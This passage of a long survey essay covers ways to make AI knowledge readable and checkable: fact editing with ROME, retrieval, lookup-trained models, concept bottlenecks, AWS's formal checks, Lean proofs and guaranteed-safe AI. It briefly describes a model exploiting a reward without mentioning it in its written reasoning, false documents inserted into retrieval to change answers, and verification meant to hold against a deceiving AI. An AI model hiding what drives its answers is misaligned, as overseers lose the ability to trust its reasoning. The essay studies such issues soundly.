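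The most serious limitation is that GPTKB doesn't show what drives the model's behaviour. Deleting an assertion from Cyc can change what it concludes, but deleting a triple from GPTKB has no effect on GPT-4.1, which doesn't consult GPTKB. An auditor could still use a triple to predict the model's other answers. If GPTKB lists Curie's birthplace as the Russian Empire, the model should also place her there when asked to sort Nobel laureates by the state they were born in. Passing several such tests would be better evidence of a belief than the triple alone. But 100 million triples are far too many to test this way, so the auditor would have to choose the ones that matter.

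## Storing facts and concepts where people can read and change them

Correcting an entry in GPTKB doesn't correct the model it came from. Researchers have tried several ways to let people change what a model does by changing something they can read. They have rewritten the weights behind a fact, put the fact in the prompt, trained the model to look facts up, and made it predict named concepts before it answers.

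### Rewriting one fact in the weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an influential editing method called ROME. They first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model three times on each fact:

1. They ran it normally and saved its activations.
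2. They added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually made the model name the wrong city.
3. They kept the noise but put back one of the saved activations.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at a single point in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers contributed much more there than attention layers did.

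ROME treats one of these feed-forward layers as a table, W, that turns a key into a value. Suppose that someone wants the model to answer that Marie Curie was born in Paris. ROME computes the key k\* that the layer receives for her name and searches for a value v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer. It then changes W so that k\* produces v\*. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

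$$s(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k^*)\cdot k}{(C^{-1}k^*)\cdot k^*}$$

where C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps ROME avoid disturbing them. The factor s is 1 for Curie's own key and should be close to 0 for most others. As in ordinary training, though, a similar key, such as the one for her daughter Irène, can get part of the change.

An inference engine could combine the new birthplace in a knowledge base with (Paris, country, France) and derive that Curie was born in France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited networks also produce such derived facts. The table uses Curie to illustrate four of their tests. The percentages are ROME's results on GPT-2 for all questions of each type, not for Curie in particular.

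| Question after the edit | Correct answer | Accuracy on this type of question |
|---|---|---|
| In which country was Marie Curie born? | France | 37.9% |
| Where was Pierre Curie's wife born? | Paris | 37.7% |
| Whom did Marie Curie marry? | Pierre Curie, as before | 37.6% |
| Where was Maria Skłodowska born? | Paris | At least 86.8% |

Cohen and colleagues left out failed edits and questions that depended on facts the model lacked, so a missing fact about where Paris is can't explain the poor result for countries. They also examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them and avoided answering in 45%. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text. So when an edit fails to change the model's answer for Curie's country of birth to France, the model may not give its original answer either.

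A much simpler method, which leaves the weights alone and begins the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, did better. On LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. The models tested are small and old by current standards, and ROME did better on larger ones.

Later researchers found that the edits were less reliable than earlier tests had suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of teaching a model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. The usual test supplied the correct beginning of the answer and then checked the next part, so a model that would have started with the wrong name could still get credit for "Coppola". The test also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any nonsense that followed. When Yang and colleagues let the models answer normally, the average success rate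 of six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in sequence, it fell to about 10%.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what the successful edits had changed. They edited models to say that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Across nine editing methods, Llama 3 8B completed such sentences with the edited answer 52–89% of the time on three datasets, but less than 10% on a fourth.

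This test alone isn't conclusive, because "not English" is a natural thing to write about a French actress. But the researchers also did the reverse, teaching the model that her mother tongue was *not* English and then asking what it was. In 34–92% of cases, depending on the method and dataset, the model gave the answer it had just been taught was wrong. In another test, one method made the model Qwen2.5 produce the new answer for 93% of the facts in one dataset, but the model was right only 37% of the time when it had to judge the same facts true or false. The edits seem to have linked names to words more than they changed the model's beliefs.

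### Putting the fact in the prompt

Many products rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The program can also search a knowledge graph. *KARLA* (2026), for example, describes a method for having a language model answer from an existing knowledge base, which may contain millions of triples.

GraphRAG, which Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, builds a graph from a collection of documents before answering questions about them. A language model extracts the things and relations the documents mention, a program groups closely connected things, and the model writes a summary of each group. The summaries help with broad questions that no single passage answers, such as what the collection's main themes are. They also make corrections harder, because after an editor fixes a triple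 in the graph, the summaries can still contain the old fact until somebody regenerates them.

Even when the prompt contains the right passage, the model may not follow it. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) gives a procedure for measuring this. Researchers ask a question without context to get the model's own answer, then ask it again with a text that contradicts that answer. They record whether the second answer follows the model's memory, the text, or neither.

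*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several studies whose results vary widely. In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced one name in a passage with another, and models kept their learned answer 47% of the time. In 2024 Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time. The quality of the evidence probably explains part of the difference. A biography that places Curie's birth in Paris but still describes her Polish school is less convincing than a consistent one. The models had also changed between the two studies.

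Models can also follow a text too readily. In a 2025 study that *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks it should have answered from its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible contradictory text. This helps an editor whose documents are correct, but it also lets anyone who can insert a false document change the answers.

One of the main reasons to use retrieval is to keep facts that change over time up to date. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that these were the facts for which models were least likely to use the prompt over what they had memorised, and that a fact's changeability predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. Researchers have also looked for attention heads (parts of attention layers) that favour either memory or the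 prompt, hoping to control which one the model uses. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the same head can switch roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

Retrieval also does little to help people delete facts. If someone removes every document about Curie's birth from the collection, the model can still answer "Warsaw" from its weights.

### Training a model to look facts up

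A model that had never memorised Curie's birthplace would have to depend on the readable copy. Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020) took an early step in this direction in *Facts as Experts* by adding a memory of triples to a language model. In their example, the model fills in Charles Darwin's birthplace. It converts its activations at the blank into a query, which selects the key (Charles Darwin, born in). The memory returns "United Kingdom", and the model combines this with the rest of the text to choose an answer.

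A person could replace the stored answer without retraining. Verga and colleagues report that the model could then give the new answer even if it contradicted the training text. However, the rest of the network could still memorise the same facts during training.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed the training itself to discourage this. GPT-4o marked up the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark up the whole of a Wikipedia collection. A sentence about Napoleon then looks roughly like this:

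Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The model trains on this text with the loss

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where m is 0 for the value that the database returns and 1 for almost everything else. The model gains nothing by predicting the date inside the brackets. It does gain by asking for the right fact, and by copying the date into the sentence afterwards.

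The resulting database had 54.6 million triples, and the models had 124 to 382 million weights. The largest model answered 50.8% of questions about obscure subjects correctly, compared with 22.7% for a model of the same size trained the ordinary way. The biographies it wrote were almost as accurate as those of Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. The researchers later changed "large memory" to "limited memory", which describes the aim better.

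Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) tested deletion in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, using a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. They applied the lookup training to a Llama model with 1 billion weights, then deleted the database entries for 5% of the material. A statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about the deleted authors from those of a model that had never trained on them. Deletion didn't harm the model's other abilities, whereas a leading method that changes the weights made the model somewhat worse.

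Fictional authors are an easy case for deletion, because the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Deleting the entry for Marie Curie's birthplace would still leave clues in texts about her Polish childhood and about polonium, the element she named after Poland. A later question about her birthplace might also return that of her daughter Irène, because the system accepts an entry that is similar enough to the request.

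Changing a database entry can also leave related entries inconsistent with it. If the database contains both (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw) and (Marie Curie, country of birth, Poland), changing the first to Paris doesn't change the second. But an editor can at least find both entries, or add a rule that derives the country from the city, whereas ROME edits a model's weights, which contain no such entries to inspect.

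Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, dropped the requirement that facts be triples. Their model searches with its own activations instead of writing out a query such as "Napoleon, birth date", and the database returns a short piece of text linked to its source. With 360 million weights, the model answered about 21% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, roughly as many as GPT-4o-mini and more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the benchmark tests what models remember and the smaller model could look things up.

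This flexibility makes the database harder to read. An auditor can see that an entry contains "Warsaw" and which document it came from, but the key is a list of numbers. The system also creates an entry for every marked mention of a fact, so an editor who wanted to change Curie's birthplace would have to find every one of those entries.

To find out how much the models still remembered, both teams switched off the database:

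| Test | Model | Ordinary training | Lookup training | Lookup training, database off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of biographies | Zhao and colleagues, 382 million weights | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Completing factual statements | Zhao and colleagues, 382 million weights | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| Accuracy of biographies | Feldman and colleagues, 360 million weights | 10.0% | 34.2% | 18.7% |
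| Completing factual statements | Feldman and colleagues, 360 million weights | 46.3% | 47.4% | 27.4% |
| Hard factual questions | Feldman and colleagues, 360 million weights | 0.3% | 21.2% | 0.7% |

The models depended on the database, but they could still complete many of the statements without it. Some of these completions may be guesses. For example, one item describes someone as "an Indian" followed by a blank, and a model could guess the answer, "actor", without having heard of the person. Still, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights, so an auditor who doesn't find a fact in the database can't assume the model lacks it.

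### Predicting named concepts first

Concept bottleneck models apply a similar idea to classification. The model first scores each concept on a list, then uses only those scores to choose its answer. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built one that identified birds from features such as wing colour. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct that score and see whether the answer changes.

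The answer has to depend on the scores, but the scores may contain more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from male blackbirds, and its only concept is "black feathers". Both birds are black, so the concept should not help. But during training the model can learn to give crows a score of 0.95 and blackbirds 0.85, and to answer "crow" above 0.9. It then classifies every bird correctly, and both scores look reasonable. If a person sees that a blackbird is black and raises its score to 1, the model will call it a crow.

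Rounding all the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the hidden information in this example, but the model would then have to guess. In 2022 Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez showed that one cause of the problem is an incomplete list of concepts. Adding "larger than a pigeon" would solve it here, though in general somebody has to work out which concepts are missing. Giving the model a side channel of unnamed numbers can also restore accuracy. But the more the answer depends on the side channel, the less a person can change the answer by correcting the concepts.

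Labelling also takes expert labour. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, say this has limited the use of these models, which is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck again. They use language models to supply the labels and estimate how far to trust each one. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes language models with a layer in which each neuron must learn one named concept. The method can handle datasets of more than 500,000 texts without using GPT-4 to label them.

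A model may need only a few dozen concepts to classify a review as positive or negative. Writing a review requires grammar, facts and style, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts involved. A model that writes text therefore needs many unnamed units in addition to the named concepts, and its designers have to stop those units from carrying the information that the named concepts are supposed to control.

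### Performance, coverage and engineering

Retrieval is common because developers can add it to an existing model. Lookup training and concept bottlenecks are still mostly research projects. Storing concepts readably can make a model worse when the list of concepts is too short, as leakage shows. The evidence so far suggests that storing facts readably does not. Lookup training made Zhao and colleagues' models better at predicting text and no worse on five tests of language understanding.

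There is a plausible reason for this. *KARLA* cites research that puts a language model's storage capacity at about two bits per weight. A model with 360 million weights could then store about 720 million bits. Feldman and colleagues' Wikipedia database has about 240 million entries, which leaves

$$\frac{720{,}000{,}000}{240{,}000{,}000} = 3 \text{ bits per entry}$$

That is enough to choose among eight possible answers. Many entries repeat the same fact, so the shortage is less severe than this suggests, but a small model clearly can't memorise everything in the database. A much larger model can store more, and nobody has yet shown that it would benefit as much.

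Coverage has improved too. The database built from Wikipedia was little help on ordinary web text, but one with 2.2 billion entries from Wikipedia and the web worked well. A bigger database could also return more wrong facts, as *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) warns about its own design. When Feldman and colleagues made their database nine times larger, their model predicted encyclopedia text only slightly less accurately. However, wrong retrievals were already the main cause of its errors on questions about obscure subjects.

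Like GPTKB, these databases lack most of the common sense in Cyc, such as the fact that you have to be awake to eat. Zhao and colleagues leave such abstract knowledge to future work, so for now it stays in the weights, where an auditor can't look it up.

The engineering may be the hardest obstacle for a company that already has a good model, because it would have to annotate its training text and train a new model from scratch. Smaller models can do the annotation, and Feldman and colleagues have released annotations for 90 billion tokens (pieces of text). But developers usually train a model further after this initial training, for example to follow instructions. This changes the activations the model uses to search the database, so the old keys may no longer match. Feldman and colleagues list adapting the database to a retrained model as an open problem.

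## Checking a model's answers with formal logic

Developers can also check a model's answers with a separate program that tests them against explicit rules. Unlike lookup databases and concept layers, this doesn't change the model, so it works with any model, even one whose weights the developers can't see. Wrong answers do little harm as long as the program catches them.

### Translating a park's prices

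*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, mostly at Amazon Web Services (AWS), illustrates the method with an imaginary park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee for it. Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting fee with credit, which they buy in steps of $5 at 60 cents per dollar of credit. Anyone who uses credit gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

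A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. AWS's product, Automated Reasoning checks, tests the answer like this:

1. A language model translates the policy into formal rules, R. One of them is that in the low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the regular fee.
2. Language models translate the conversation into premises, P (a senior, the low season, $35.40), and a conclusion, C (the visitor can't enter).
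3. A solver, which is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, searches for a case where R and P are true and C is false. Such a case is a counterexample.
4. If no such case exists, and R and P don't contradict each other, C follows from the policy. The system then returns the relevant rules, so that another program can prove the result independently.

Here the solver finds a counterexample, in which the visitor buys $15 of credit for $9:

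| | Without credit | With $15 of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Senior discount | −$15.00 | −$9.38 |
| Processing fee | +$10.00 | +$10.00 |
| Fee before tax | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Saved by buying credit | $0 | −$6.00 |
| Amount spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.13 |
| Total with 10% tax on the amount spent | $35.75 | $35.34 |
| Total with 10% tax on the fee | $35.75 | $35.94 |

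The visitor can get in with six cents to spare. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the chatbot's answer.

The last row shows what would happen if the language model had misread the tax rule. The correct rule and the misreading are

$$\text{total} = 1.1 \times \text{spent} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{total} = \text{spent} + 0.1 \times \text{fee}$$

Both formulas are well-formed, and "the final expense" could suggest either. But under the misreading, the cheapest visit costs $35.75, so the solver would find no counterexample and certify that $35.40 is not enough. The deduction would be valid, but the visitor could in fact afford the visit.

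Such mistakes may be common. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for spotting them on 950 machine-written translations of 197 problems. In 260 cases (27%), the solver gave the expected verdict even though the translation didn't match the trusted one. Some of these translations may be defensible readings, since each problem had only one trusted translation.

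A solver can compare two translations by checking whether either could be true while the other is false. This can verify a translation only if the other is already trusted, and a developer who had a trusted translation wouldn't need another. Singh and colleagues trained a language model to rate a translation against the English text alone. It rated a matching translation above a faulty one about 96% of the time. The ratings are useful for choosing between translations, but the guarantee then depends on a neural network's ratings.

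*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a stricter method. A program uses linguistic analysis to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence, and certifies a translation only if it is equivalent to one of them. The method assumes that every derived reading is acceptable. An example from Lenat and Marcus shows why this is hard to ensure. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and do not share one mother. A program that accepted both the shared and the separate reading of each sentence could certify a translation in which all Swedes have the same mother.

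### How accurate Amazon's checks are

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and still used the 99% figure in June 2026. An and colleagues published less favorable measurements. They started with public questions about policy documents and altered some of the correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition. They then ran each of the resulting 563 examples through the system three times. In the strictest setting, three translations of each answer had to agree before the system could approve it.

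| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness: decisions that weren't wrong approvals | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| Precision: approved answers that were correct | 169/179 | 94.4% |
| Recall: correct answers that the system approved | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |
| Accuracy: all decisions that were right | 717/1,689 | 42.4% |

A system could score 100% for soundness by approving nothing, or 67% for accuracy by approving everything. The actual system failed to recognise about six out of seven correct answers on this test. An and colleagues acknowledge the low recall but defend it on the grounds that a wrong approval might promise a customer a loan at 0% interest, whereas the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to an employee. That trade-off is sensible for a bank, but "99% accuracy" is a misleading description of it. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because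 the altered examples aren't public.

The system did better after people corrected the translated rules. For Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of work raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated both wrong approvals. The test had only 62 cases, and the people correcting the rules could have seen the results for many of them.

One of the errors involved the refund rule for passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated. The policy states near the beginning that they get no refund, but much later it lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The language model translated the first statement as a rule without exceptions, which contradicted the later one, so the system flagged a correct answer about denied boarding as impossible. The flag at least alerted people to the problem. If the translation had left out the exception, the solver would have found no contradiction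 and could have approved the answer "no refund".

The system can also check only what its rules can express. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS warns that the system might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". That can happen if the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine.

### Explaining an answer after the fact

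In 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed a more ambitious way to combine Cyc with language models. They wanted users to be able to keep asking an AI "Why?" until it reached basic facts, and to learn the source of every fact and rule it used. Cyc would supply these explanations for a language model's answers, reject false answers, and draw further conclusions from a conversation. It would also generate millions or billions of common-sense statements for training new models. The language model would help translate English into CycL.

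GPT-3 did badly in an early attempt to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on 25 September 2022. The translation amazed Cyc's team at first, but it had the *date* touching the object and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus still hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts more easily than it could translate the sentence from scratch.

Cycorp had already tried a similar check on statistical correlations instead of a language model's answers. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had many correlations between patients' mutations and diseases, most of them unreliable. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation. A chain might lead from a mutation to a protein and, ten steps later, to osteoporosis. It might also predict slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could look for in the patients' records.

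This is a good way to test a hypothesis, but the chain explains only how a mutation could cause a disease, not how the statistics singled out that mutation. Similarly, Cyc could give a sound argument for a language model's answer even if the model had guessed it.

A checked answer is therefore weak evidence of what the model believes. Suppose a chatbot refuses a refund, then changes its answer because the checker's feedback is in the prompt. The customer gets the right answer, but the model may have learned nothing and could refuse the next customer if nobody runs the check. An and colleagues found that three rounds of feedback raised the share of approved answers on real policies from 9% to 46%. An auditor who saw only the approved answers would know little about what the model would have told customers without the feedback.

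Some researchers also check the model's written reasoning. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step into logic, because a correct answer can rest on a flawed argument. This can expose a bad argument, but the written argument may leave out what actually drove the answer, as when Claude Opus 4.6 chose even numbers without mentioning the reward.

### A simpler engine than Cyc's

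In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) try to meet Lenat and Marcus's 16 requirements without Cyc. They use s(CASP), an open-source reasoning program that works backwards from a question and returns its proof as the explanation. It relies on a few general mechanisms, whereas Cyc has more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners.

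It also handles exceptions more naturally than the rules in Amazon's example. The airline's policy could look like this:

1. A passenger gets no refund if the flight operated, the passenger didn't travel, and no exception applies.
2. An exception applies if the airline denied the passenger boarding.

The program treats "no exception applies" as true if it can't prove that one does. A new exception can be added with another line like the second, without changing the general rule. But if nobody adds a needed exception, the program will refuse the refund with no sign of uncertainty.

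In one application, a language model turns a conversation about restaurants into formal facts. The reasoning program identifies what information is missing, such as the customer's budget, and then makes a recommendation that it can explain. Tudor and colleagues added two requirements of their own to the original 16 and gave s(CASP) full marks on 17 of the 18, compared with seven for Cyc and four for deep learning.

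This scoring deserves some scepticism. Joaquin Arias, who helped create s(CASP), co-wrote the paper, and Tudor and colleagues assigned the marks by their own judgement, without a shared test. They gave s(CASP) full marks for broad and deep knowledge because it can take in knowledge from data, language models and simulations, but they gave Cyc none, despite its tens of millions of assertions. They make a good case that the reasoning can be simpler and more open than Cyc's, but they don't show that anyone has filled s(CASP) with a comparable amount of common-sense knowledge.

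### Mathematics

Explicit checking has worked best in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and a program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. De Moura (2026) stresses in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the kernel is small and that other programs can check exported proofs independently. Independent checks are a useful safeguard because Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.

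Mathematicians share their definitions and theorems in Mathlib, an open-source library that volunteers maintain. Like Cyc, Mathlib is a large, hand-built collection of formal knowledge, but Mathlib kept gaining users. Its growth took a lot of upkeep, since in the early years a new version of Lean could break existing libraries, which people had to keep repairing.

The work was worthwhile for mathematicians who doubted their own proofs. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, had lingering doubts about one of his proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean and made only minor corrections. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

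AI systems now write many of these formal proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify a paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematics by an internal model, many of them with Lean code. Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. OpenAI also proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes the proof's English version as mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that the result is correct.

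Translation can still go wrong, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows with Fermat's Last Theorem. A careless version in Lean might state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude 0 is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. If somebody had excluded 0 but accidentally limited n to multiples of 4, the statement would be true and Fermat himself could have proved it, and Lean would accept the proof.

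Something similar happened on a larger scale in OpenAI's release. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, while the code proves only a corollary from the paper. A reader told only that the proof was checked in Lean could easily have missed the difference.

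### Why mathematics is easier to check

Mathematicians already agree on exact definitions of terms such as "prime number", whereas even the word "expense" caused trouble at the park.

The kernel also rejects bad proofs without using anyone's time, so a model can try thousands. People need to read only the theorem and the definitions it depends on. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem itself fits on one. In Cyc, by contrast, someone had to judge nearly every one of about 30 million assertions, because each was a separate claim about the world.

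The definitions can still be long. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof was famously enormous. Somebody would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure that the Lean statement is the intended one. Xena considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

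Finally, mathematicians expose bad definitions and clumsy code when they use the results. When a company produced an AI-written proof of a theorem about packing spheres, the people already working on the proof found the code too much trouble to clean up, so they threw it away and started again, also with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues think that Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem probably has little lasting value either, because few people doubted the theorem and the code is hard to build on. Like the knowledge graphs that lasted, Mathlib has maintainers with a reason to notice its errors.

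### From theorems to the world

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes applying this division of labour to AI safety. The plan requires an explicit model of the world, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. Before an AI system acted, the verifier would have to use the world model to prove that the action met the specification, or that the chance of violating it was below some limit. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme under Dalrymple with similar aims.

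The approach doesn't require anyone to know what the AI believes, because the proof has to hold even if the AI is trying to deceive people. This is a great advantage if researchers can't read a model's beliefs reliably. But the approach depends on people getting both the world model and the specification right.

Tudor and colleagues mention work that used s(CASP) to check a model of a pump that gives patients painkillers when they press a button. A verifier might prove that the pump never delivers more than a set dose per hour. Whether that dose is safe depends on the patient's liver, on other drugs, and on whether a relative presses the button while the patient is asleep. If the model leaves out the relative, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover that case.

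This limits how much a strong proof can promise. If the chance of harm according to the model is at most ε, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \leq \varepsilon + P(\text{the model is wrong in a way that matters})$$

If ε is one in a million and the model has a 1% chance of a serious error, the total risk could still be about 1%, so a better verifier would barely reduce it.

Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft. A world model can include a range of possibilities instead of one best guess, and outsiders can look for a missing relative much more easily in an explicit model than in a network's weights. Engineers can also monitor the system and switch to a simpler, safer mode when events don't match the model. These replies are convincing for a pump or a power grid, where engineers know most of what matters, but less convincing for an AI that advises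 millions of people, because nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers all the ways its advice could go wrong.

Someone would also have to build the world model, and Cyc's history suggests that writing it by hand would take too long. *Research Agenda*, a 2025 plan for "standalone world-models", proposes having a machine learn one and write it in a symbolic language that people can read. A program would compress a large dataset by searching for the shortest description of it in a language such as Python. To save space, it would have to define useful concepts once and reuse them, much as people explain a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells. A neural network would be a long description because it has to list every weight.

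The plan also addresses the failure of earlier symbolic learning. Searching through symbolic structures may be a bad way to learn, but a process could learn in another way and still produce a symbolic result. The plan's author hoped a small group could solve the problem in three to five years.

One reader objected that a model of everything has no natural limit. Somebody could study the wrinkles in shirts forever, so the system would need its own goals to decide what was worth knowing, and a system with goals is more dangerous. The author replied that people could choose the data, and the model could store general concepts and combine them when someone asked a question. Another reader worried that an accurate world model would have to simulate people and other agents, some of whom might try to influence whoever was running it. The author agreed that this was a serious risk and suggested starting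 with physics or biology, with no agents in the data.

That reply may work for designing a drug, but it leaves out much of what a safety check needs. A model that doesn't include people can't predict that a relative will press the button.

A researcher in program induction, which studies how machines can learn programs from data, doubted that the plan had any advantage over decades of similar work, including Cyc. The author answered that a new approach can make an old problem much easier, just as cars let people travel at 120 km/h without breeding faster horses. But the first carmakers already had engines, and the plan doesn't yet have a working algorithm. The author described one of its three main subproblems as well developed in theory, another as not yet formalised and the third as almost untouched.

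Even a successful program might be hard to read. The shortest description of something is often cryptic, and the author expected some of this "annoying messiness". The new concepts would also lack English names. A reader would have to trace each definition back to familiar terms, then decide whether it described a cell, a company or something with no existing name.
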